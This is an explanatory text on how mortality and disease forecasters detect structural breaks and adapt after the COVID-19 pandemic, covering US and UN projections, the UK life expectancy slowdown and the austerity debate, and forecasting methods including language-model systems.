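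The trustees of US Social Security leave 2020 to 2023 out of their regressions. They also start the projection from the trend fitted to the other twelve years, rather than from the recorded rate for 2024, so that one unusual year has less influence (Social Security Administration, *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report*, 2026).

Leaving out 2020 to 2023 gives only partial protection, because any pandemic effect still present in 2024 stays in the data, and 2024 strongly affects the fitted line because it is far from the other years. If all twelve years had equal weight, a death rate 3% above the earlier trend in 2024 would slow the estimated decline by about 0.14 percentage points a year and raise the starting level by about 1.5%. The slowdown would be substantial, since the decline from 2009 to 2024 averaged only 0.44% a year. The trustees' weights are unequal,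 so the actual effect differs.

The trustees' 2026 report assumed higher death rates, which improved Social Security's long-term balance by 0.09% of taxable payroll because fewer pensions would be paid. Lower assumed fertility worsened the balance by 0.35%. In *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (Munnell, 2026), Alicia Munnell of Boston College welcomed the new fertility assumption but called the mortality assumptions "unpersuasive" and argued that they hide part of the bad news.

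Other American projections are more optimistic. The trustees expect life expectancy at birth to be 81.7 years in 2056. The Congressional Budget Office expects 82.3, assuming that after 2028 death rates at each age will fall at their average pace from 1950 to 2019, a period that excludes the pandemic. The Census Bureau's 2023 projections give 83.8. The highest of these is 2.1 years above the lowest, about four times the largest effect in the simplified example above, so assumptions about long-term progress probably matter more for 2056 than the treatment of the pandemic does.

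The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which covers every country, leaves 2020 to 2023 out of its life expectancy model. It assumes that countries returned to their pre-pandemic paths in 2024, but adjusts the 2024 and 2025 figures for five places in crisis (China, Libya, the State of Palestine, Syria and Türkiye) to allow a gradual recovery.

The UN's demographers had very little data to check their assumption of a recovery. By March 2024 only five countries, with 1% of the world's deaths, had supplied complete registration figures by age and sex for 2023. For countries without adequate registration, even the pandemic's death toll is partly modelled, because the demographers added the WHO's estimates of excess deaths to an estimate of normal mortality. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, a press release, puts world life expectancy at 73.3 years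 in 2024, up from 70.9 during the pandemic. The UN's estimates end on 1 January 2024, so the 73.3 is a projection, and the recovery follows from the assumption. The 2024 edition was still the flagship report on the UN's website in 2026.

| Projection | Treatment of the pandemic | What happens to a lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| CMI_2025 (UK) | An overlay from 2020 that halves each year | It appears as slower underlying improvement |
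| 2026 trustees' report (US) | Leaves 2020–2023 out of the regressions | It enters through the figure for 2024 |
| *World Population Prospects 2024* (UN) | Leaves out 2020–2023 and assumes a return to the old path in 2024 | The assumption excludes it |

### Back to the old level or back to the old trend

The newest figures look like a full recovery. American life expectancy was 79.0 years in 2024, compared with 78.8 in 2019, according to Xu and colleagues' report on mortality in 2024. Hayden's *U.S. Life Expectancy Reaches New Record High in 2025* (2026) gives 2025 as a likely further record and names the fall in overdose deaths as one of the main reasons. In Singapore, life expectancy reached 83.9 years in 2025 (AsiaOne, *Singapore's life expectancy rises to 83.9 years in 2025*, 2026). In England and Wales, the age-standardised death rate in 2025 was the lowest on record. Its annual average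 had risen from 1.22% in the winter of 2018–19 to 1.49% in September 2020, according to the CMI's *Mortality monitor* (2026).

A record life expectancy after the pandemic shows only that mortality is back at its old level. Death rates normally fall from year to year, so mortality may still be higher than the earlier trend would predict. Singapore's life expectancy was 83.7 years in both 2019 and 2024. Even a gain of 0.1 years annually from 2019 would have taken it to 84.3 by 2025, 0.4 years above the actual figure of 83.9.

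Whether mortality is back on its old trend depends on which trend the analyst uses. Compared with the 2015 to 2019 average, the death rate in England and Wales was about 10% higher in 2020, 4% higher in 2021, 1% higher in 2022, about the same in 2023, 4% lower in 2024 and 6% lower in 2025. Improvement had slowed well before the pandemic, from more than 2% a year for most of 2002 to 2011 to about 0.5% a year in the later 2010s. If these rates are extended from 2017, the middle of the reference period, the 2025 death rate is below the slower trend but well above the faster one.

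| Assumed yearly improvement from 2017 | Expected change by 2025 | Actual death rate in 2025, compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −4% | 2% lower |
| 1% | −8% | 2% higher |
| 2% | −15% | 10% higher |

If mortality would have followed the slow trend without the pandemic, then the pandemic's effect has gone and something has improved more than expected. If it would have fallen slightly faster, by 1% a year, then mortality is still a little higher than expected. The data for 2020 to 2025 are not enough to tell which trend is right, because a slower trend with no lasting effect and a faster trend with a lasting effect could both explain the same figures.

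Even if mortality has returned to its old trend, the pandemic may have had lasting effects, because the total combines effects that can cancel. If the after-effects of infection and missed treatment raise death rates by 2%, while the early deaths of frail people lower them by 2%, mortality will match its old trend. The second effect fades as new people become frail, but the first may persist, in which case mortality would rise above the trend later. In the United States, the fall in overdose deaths could similarly hide a lasting rise in deaths from other causes.

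Changes in total mortality can also differ from changes at particular ages. In England and Wales the death rate in 2025 was 7% below the 2015–2019 average at ages 60 to 79, but 2% above it at ages 20 to 59. Most deaths occur at older ages, so the overall rate mostly reflects the improvement there. The higher mortality among younger adults could be due to the pandemic or to trends that began before it, and a comparison with a five-year average is not enough to determine which.

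Some lasting changes are too small to see in a national total, so analysts can find them only by looking at causes of death separately. England has about 1,750 more alcohol-specific deaths a year than it did in 2019, which adds only about 0.3% to a total of roughly half a million. If heavier drinking during the lockdowns caused much of this rise, it is a lasting effect of the pandemic. A forecaster who dropped 2020 to 2022 from the alcohol series and assumed a return to its old path would have been badly wrong, even though the same method worked well for total deaths.

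## Detecting a break and forecasting after it

The pandemic was obvious in mortality series without a statistical test. The slowdown in mortality improvement before it was much harder to see, because each year's figure was still within the usual variation. A forecaster who sees several surprising figures in a row has to decide whether the process has changed, and then how much of the old record is still worth using.

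### Tests for a break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one model to the whole series, then separate models to the years before and after the date, and checks how far the separate models reduce the squared errors. Suppose a country changes its referral rules after year 6. Recorded cases are 98, 102, 101, 99, 97 and 103 before the change and 106, 104, 108, 102, 105 and 105 after it. A single average of 102.5 leaves squared errors of 123 in total, while separate averages of 100 and 105 leave 48. The test statistic is

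F = (reduction in squared errors ÷ extra parameters) ÷ (remaining squared errors ÷ (observations − parameters))

which here is (75 ÷ 1) ÷ (48 ÷ 10) = 15.6. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 4.96 only 5% of the time, so the evidence for a break is strong. For a series with a trend, the analyst compares one line with two.

When a single date is tested, it has to come from outside the data. An analyst who tests the year where the graph seems to bend will often find breaks that are not there. The analyst can instead try every date and keep the largest F, but the threshold must then be higher. For one changing parameter and a long series, it rises from 3.84 to nearly 9. In 1998 the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this search to several breaks. Their method finds the dates that give the smallest squared errors for one break, two breaks and so on, and tests whether each additional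 break improves the fit enough to keep it.

These tests need data on both sides of a break. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, note that the tests typically set aside the last 5% to 15% of the sample. In 28 years of annual figures, 15% is about four years, and these recent years matter most to a forecaster.

Epidemiologists more often use joinpoint regression, the method used to date the turns in the American overdose series. The US National Cancer Institute distributes the usual program, and researchers use it to report, for example, that a cancer death rate fell by 1% a year until some date and by 2% a year afterwards. Joinpoint regression suits changes in slope because its segments must meet. A level shift, such as the fall in pneumonia deaths when the codes changed in 1999, appears as a short and implausibly steep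 segment between two joinpoints. The user also sets the maximum number of joinpoints, which can strongly affect the results.

### Monitors, false alarms and delay

A forecaster who repeats a 5% test every month will eventually get a false alarm. Monitoring methods are designed for repeated use, and the best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each month the forecaster measures the forecast error in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to a running total, which restarts from zero whenever it would turn negative. Errors of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 give totals of 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. None of these errors is unusual alone, but the total grows because they are all positive. The forecaster declares a break when the total passes a threshold.

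The average waiting times in the table come from a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed errors and a monitor that tests only for increases.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay after a shift of one standard deviation | Delay after a shift of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 119 months | 6 months | 17 months |
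| 4 | 338 months | 8 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 938 months | 10 months | 38 months |

Adding up the errors makes detection much faster. A rule that used only the latest month, with one false alarm in 338 months, would take about 25 months to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 8 for the CUSUM. But no threshold gives both quick detection and few false alarms. At one false alarm in 28 years for each disease, an agency that watches 100 diseases would get three or four a year. With annual data the table's months become years, so the CUSUM would take about eight years to detect a shift as large as the usual year-to-year variation.

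Eklund and colleagues tested whether a CUSUM of a different design, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, improved forecasts. In one set of simulations, the average of the series shifted upwards in period 110, and the forecaster predicted each period from 100 to 150. After an alarm, the forecaster waited five periods and then moved gradually to a model fitted only to the new data. The table gives the forecast error relative to a model that ignores the break, so figures below 1 are better. The shifts are in standard deviations of the noise.

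| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, then switch gradually | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Use only the latest 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Use only the latest 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Average the forecasts from all window lengths | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Monitoring for breaks did not harm the forecasts but improved them little, probably because the alarm came late and the switch to new data took another 25 periods. Methods that always gave recent data more weight did better without trying to detect breaks. The forecaster in this experiment also knew that there would be at most one break, which real forecasters don't know.

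### The slowdown in UK life expectancy

UK life expectancy rose by about 17 weeks a year from 2006 to 2011, but only about 4 weeks a year from 2011 to 2016. In June 2018 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) tested whether and when the trend had changed. It fitted segmented regressions, which are similar to joinpoint models, to age-standardised death rates in England and Wales from 1990 to 2017. The rate for men in England fell by an average of 8.6 deaths per 100,000 each quarter until 2011 and by 1.3 afterwards. For women, the average quarterly fall shrank from 4.3 to 0.2. The change was statistically significant for both sexes.

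The dates were less certain. ONS repeated the analysis a year later with one more year of data, and some of them moved:

| Group | Break, using data to 2017 | Break, using data to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, England | Year to March 2012 | Year to March 2012 |
| Women, England | Year to March 2014 | Year to March 2014 |
| Men under 75, England | Year to March 2010 | Year to December 2010 |
| Women, Wales | Year to June 1996 | Year to June 2014 |

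Adding one year of data moved the estimated break for Welsh women by 18 years. The basic model allowed only one break, but the series had probably bent twice, first when improvement sped up around the turn of the century and again when it slowed. A small change in the data could therefore switch the estimated break from one bend to the other. When ONS allowed two breaks, several groups of older women showed faster improvement followed by a slowdown. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (2025) also allowed only one joinpoint, to avoid picking up small fluctuations, so its method carries the same risk.

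ONS used twelve-month rates that it recalculated every quarter, so neighbouring points share nine months of deaths. This smooths out bad winters, but it also means the points are not independent. Unless the regression allowed for that, the published intervals for the break dates are too narrow.

The size of the slowdown depends on the comparison period. The demographer Mike Murphy of the London School of Economics pointed out in 2019 that improvement in the early 2000s had been the fastest for 70 years. If life expectancy had kept rising by 17 weeks a year, it would have been about 1.3 years higher in 2016 than it was. At 10 weeks a year, the average from 1960 to 2010, it would have been about 0.6 years higher. More than half of the 1.3-year gap therefore comes from treating an unusually good period as normal.

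### Why the date did not settle the cause

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The government that took office in May 2010 began large cuts in public spending, which critics call austerity. Several winters after 2011 had many influenza deaths. And some gains may have ended, since the generations that benefited most from giving up smoking had already done so, while more older people were living with several illnesses. Epidemiologists call this last kind of explanation a cohort effect.

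The dates of the break roughly fit austerity. In the first ONS analysis, the break for men under 75 came before the new government took office, and in the second it came a few months afterwards. Even a precise date would not help much in identifying the cause, because the cuts took effect over several years and could take longer to affect health. When a cause builds up gradually, the estimated break comes some time after the cause begins.

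Influenza is the easiest of the three to test, because it kills mainly in winter. UKHSA's *Why have increases in life expectancy slowed down in England* (2018) reports that winter peaks contributed to the slowdown, but that improvement had also slowed in other months. *Changes in health in the countries of the UK* (2018) attributes large year-to-year swings to influenza, but not the overall trend. Influenza therefore probably made the slowdown worse in some years without being its main cause.

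Break dates at different ages are more informative about cohort effects than the overall break date. A generation's smoking history should affect people aged 75–79 about a decade before those aged 85–89, while a spending cut should affect all ages at about the same time. In the second ONS analysis, the breaks for English men aged 75–79, 80–84, 85–89 and 90 or over all fell in twelve-month periods ending between March and September 2012. This counts against a pure cohort effect, though the interval for men aged 85–89 covers more than four years, and the single breaks for older women are in the 1990s.

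The case for austerity as the cause rests partly on timing and partly on who suffered. Walsh, Dundas and colleagues (2022), in *Bearing the burden of austerity*, fitted segmented regressions to British death rates from 1981 to 2019 and measured excess deaths from 2012 against the trend up to 2011. They attribute the change largely to government policy. *Austerity policies and falling life expectancy in disadvantaged areas in Scotland* (2026) calls austerity the most likely cause and notes that life expectancy fell in the poorest areas. Cuts to benefits and services would probably have this effect, since poor people depend on them most. Broadbent, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Austerity Responsible for the Stalled Mortality Trends Across Many High-Income Countries*, screened 5,720 studies. Of the seven that qualified, six reported harm from austerity and one reported no effect. The evidence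 is fairly consistent, but governments usually cut spending after an economic crisis, and the crisis may damage health too.

The main argument against a purely British cause is that life expectancy gains slowed in other countries too. Steel, Ford and Schmidt (2021), in *Slowdown in Life Expectancy Improvements for European Countries From 2000 to 2019*, found smaller gains after 2010 than before in all 17 European countries studied. Heart disease and stroke contributed most to the slowdown, which suggests that long-running progress against them was fading in all these countries. But the UK slowed more than any of the others except Ireland. Its gain was 2.13 years smaller in the second period than in the first, compared with 0.75 years in Denmark. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Life expectancy gains in England and Wales among worst* (2019) reports that life expectancy in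 England and Wales rose by 0.4 years for men and 0.1 for women between 2011 and 2016, against medians of 1.0 and 0.7 in 22 other rich countries.

Supporters of the austerity explanation reply that many other countries cut spending too, and *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* (2025) argues that economic policy is the underlying cause across rich countries. That could explain the international pattern, but it would have to explain Denmark's slowdown as well as Britain's. *Long-term negative divergence in mortality at ages 25–49 years* (2026) finds that Britain was already falling behind similar countries on death rates in this age group in 1990, before the cuts, although austerity may have made matters worse.

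The evidence fits a slowdown that many countries shared, plus a further slowdown in Britain to which austerity probably contributed. It doesn't show how large each part is. Researchers learned more from comparing seasons, ages, rich and poor areas, and countries than from dating the break more precisely. The causes also matter for forecasts, because better health service funding might restore some of the lost improvement, but the gains from a generation giving up smoking can't be repeated.

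### Why level shifts do the most damage

A forecaster may have to publish figures long before anyone agrees on what caused a break. The economists David Hendry, Michael Clements and Jennifer Castle have studied how forecasts fail in this situation. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) sort forecast errors by source and conclude that repeated errors in the same direction come from level shifts that the model does not include. Other flaws in a model usually cause errors that average out.

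Take a series in which each year's figure depends on the one before:

this year = 50 + 0.5 × last year + random shock

Suppose a model forecasts each year's value as a constant of 50 plus 0.5 (the persistence) times the previous year's value. The series then has an average of 50 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 100. If the constant rises to 70, the average becomes 140, but the old model still uses 50, so its forecast is 20 too low on average every year. In the first year the series rises to about 120 and the model forecasts 100. Once the series has settled at 140, the model forecasts 50 + 0.5 × 140 = 120, which is still a move back towards the old average.

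Other mistakes do less harm. Suppose the persistence rises to 0.7 while the average stays at 100, so the true rule becomes 30 + 0.7 × last year. The old model's forecasts are then too high in some years and too low in others, and the errors cancel. Leaving out a cause such as influenza makes forecasts less precise, but does not bias them as long as influenza is no worse on average than before. Both mistakes can still distort the estimated effect of a policy.

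The simplest alternative is to forecast that next year will be the same as this year. After the shift, these forecasts are too low by 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 in successive years, and soon they are right on average, because the latest figure already reflects every change in the process, whether or not the forecaster knows about it. The forecasts are also noisier, because they treat each random shock as permanent. If v is the variance of the yearly shocks, the correct model's errors have variance v, while the errors of "same as last year" have variance 2v ÷ (1 + persistence), which is 1.33v here. The reduction in bias outweighs this extra variance after a large shift but not after a small one. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 10, "same as last year" is more accurate than the old model only when the average has moved by more than about 11.5.

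### Ways of adapting

Differencing applies the same idea to a model. Instead of forecasting the level, the forecaster uses the model to forecast the change:

forecast = this year + 0.5 × (this year − last year)

Differencing removes the constant, so a shift in it cannot cause lasting forecast errors. Intercept correction keeps the original model and adds its latest error to the next forecast. Here, adding the whole error turns the original formula into the differenced one, so both methods give the same forecast. Adding the average of the last few errors instead makes the forecasts less noisy but slower to adjust to a break.

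| Method | Too low by, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Error variance once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | v |
| Same as last year | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.33v |
| Differenced model, or correction by the last error | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2v |
| Correction by the average of the last four errors | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1.25v |

No method helps in year 1, because the break came after the forecast. Clements and Hendry acknowledge that such rules track events rather than predict them.

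The methods fail after a pulse. Suppose the jump of 20 in year 1 was a single outbreak, after which the constant returned to 50. The old model then forecasts year 2 correctly, while "same as last year" is 10 too high and the differenced model is 20 too high. Correcting by the average of the last four errors makes forecasts 5 too high for four years.

Late reports cause a similar mistake. If the true figure is 100 but only 90 cases have arrived, the old model forecasts 95, "same as last year" forecasts 90 and the differenced model forecasts 85. A forecaster should therefore correct for late reports before using any of these methods.

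A change in slope needs a different remedy from a change in level. UK life expectancy began to rise more slowly in 2011, so "same as last year" would have been a little too low every year. "Same change as last year" adapts to a new slope within a year or two, but it is extremely noisy. If yearly figures scatter independently around a trend, its errors have six times the variance of the scatter. English death rates fell significantly in 2014 and rose significantly in 2015, so the rule would have forecast a further improvement after the first year and a further deterioration after the second. Averaging the change over five or ten years is safer, but the old slope then takes that long to drop out of the average completely.

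Choosing an estimation window involves the same compromise. In Eklund and colleagues' simulations, using only the latest 20 periods gave the best results after a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and the worst when nothing had changed. Averaging the forecasts from all window lengths was never more than 1% worse than ignoring the break and was up to 16% better after the shifts in the table. When breaks in persistence recurred at random, averaging never did worse than ignoring them. Eklund and colleagues also tested the methods on many British and American economic series and found that none was always best.

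Averaging the forecasts of different models also gives some protection against a break. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 10 and the old model is averaged with "same as last year", the combined forecast has a mean squared error of 108 when the mean of the series has not moved, against 100 for the old model and 133 for the simple rule. If the mean has moved from 100 to 110, the combination does best, with 115 against 125 and 133. If it has moved to 140, the combination's error is 208, much lower than the old model's 500 but higher than the simple rule's 133. Averaging cannot help if every model is fitted to the old regime, because all of them are then wrong in the same direction.

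Adding a dummy variable, the obvious remedy for a break whose date is known, can make forecasts worse. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a simple model with one persistence term to monthly British output in 2019 and 2020, which included the lockdowns. The model fitted those two years very badly but forecast the next eighteen months well. Adding seven dummy variables made the fit excellent and the forecasts poor.

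Castle and her co-authors attribute the simple model's success to its estimate of persistence. If a model does not allow for a shift, this estimate moves towards 1, and the model forecasts roughly the same value as last period. The dummies removed this accidental protection without describing the break correctly. A dummy handles only a change in the constant, but an average can also move because the persistence changes. In the example above, raising the persistence from 0.5 to about 0.64 and leaving the constant at 50 would also move the average to 140. They therefore add a second term that lets the persistence change on the same date, which markedly improved forecasts after breaks of this kind.

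### Telling a forecasting model about the break

All of these methods react to a break after it has happened. Predicting one is much harder. According to Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, the break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, the model must use that information, the forecaster must have a way of choosing the right model, and the forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful. They distinguish the ordinary influences on a series from the events that disrupt them, such as new laws, wars and inventions. Health forecasters sometimes know about these events in advance. For example, anyone forecasting American hospital admissions in early 2024 could have known that compulsory reporting would lapse on 30 April, though not which hospitals would stop reporting.

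Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, tested how much it helps to know only the date of a break. They first used artificial series in which one linear relationship replaced another partway through. Neural networks that were not given the date made errors almost ten times the usual size just after the change. A network given the date in advance avoided this jump in error because it stopped relying on the old relationship, even though it had no information about the new one.

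They then took Thai infectious disease data from 1980 to 2021 and extracted periods of 30 observations around known policy changes. They used a pretrained model, which learns general patterns beforehand and can forecast a new series without further training. They gave it the other periods as examples and had it predict the next three observations in the period being tested. Adding each observation's distance in time from the policy change reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. As theory predicts, the advantage faded afterwards, once the effects of the change began to appear in the data.

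The test was easier than real forecasting. Every version of the model, including the one without dates, was also given the direction of the expected change. A health ministry may be wrong about the direction, because policies sometimes do nothing or backfire. If the researchers assigned the directions after seeing the outcomes, the forecasts used information that a real forecaster would not have had. The paper does not specify which version of the Thai data they used, so the model may have started from corrected figures that were not yet available at the time.

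In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict, every week from June 2021 to December 2022, whether COVID-19 hospital admissions in each of the 50 US states would fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially. The model used recent trends, vaccination rates, descriptions of public health policies and reports on new variants. The researchers trained it on data up to May 2021 and did not retrain it. Once each week's outcomes arrived, the system wrote short notes on its mistakes, turned recurring ones into rules, and retrieved relevant notes and rules for later forecasts. A monitor flagged a change when errors rose well above their earlier average or when a new variant became dominant.

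In Florida in June 2022, for example, admissions had been mostly stable for five weeks, but the BA.5 variant was spreading. The system retrieved a rule drawn from similar cases and a note on how admissions had risen when an earlier variant arrived. It correctly forecast a moderate rise. Without the notes and rules, the same language model forecast stable admissions.

The table shows the share of correct predictions in each period, named after the variant that dominated it.

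| Forecaster | Delta | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble | 39% | 46% | 47% | 14% | 17% | 33% |
| Language model without memory | 59% | 71% | 64% | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| EpiEvolve | 62% | 75% | 69% | 56% | 58% | 63% |

After a new variant took over, EpiEvolve needed two weeks on average to return to its normal accuracy, compared with five for the model without memory. Those averages cover only four changes of variant. Recovery is also relative to each method's own later accuracy, so a method that forecasts poorly could still recover quickly. Removing the monitor lowered overall accuracy only from 63% to 61% and lengthened the recovery by a week.

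The gain came from memory, because the language model without memory was given the same reports on variants and policies. Lu and colleagues did not test a version without the reports, so their experiment does not measure how much the reports improved the forecasts.

The poor result for the Forecast Hub, which combined the forecasts of about forty teams, is weak evidence of how well those teams anticipated turning points. The teams forecast numbers of admissions, each with a range, and Lu and colleagues converted the combined forecast into one of the five categories. They sorted its 23 published quantiles, which are points across the range, into the categories and chose the category that contained the most. Suppose 8 of them indicate a substantial fall, 3 a moderate fall, 4 stability, 3 a moderate rise and 5 a substantial rise. The median forecast is stability, but the conversion records a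 substantial fall. The conversion would most distort uncertain forecasts, which are common at turning points. Random guessing among five categories would be right 20% of the time, so scores of 14% and 17% suggest a problem with the conversion. An averaged forecast probably lags at turning points, since most of the forecasts in it extend recent trends, but this comparison is not good evidence of how much.

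The Hub's teams also worked in real time. EpiEvolve saw each week's outcomes only after making its forecasts, but Lu and colleagues do not say whether its inputs were the figures available that week or later revisions. EpiEvolve used Qwen3-14B, a language model that Alibaba released in 2025, so the model's original training text probably included accounts of the BA.5 wave. The version without memory had the same advantage, so this does not explain EpiEvolve's lead over it, but it makes the comparison with the Hub unfair.

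Neither study compared its system with a rule as simple as "same as last week". Such rules are hard to beat soon after a level shift, and they need no news, dates or training. Until someone makes that comparison on real-time data, it is unclear whether either system forecasts better after a break than a method a health department could run in a spreadsheet.
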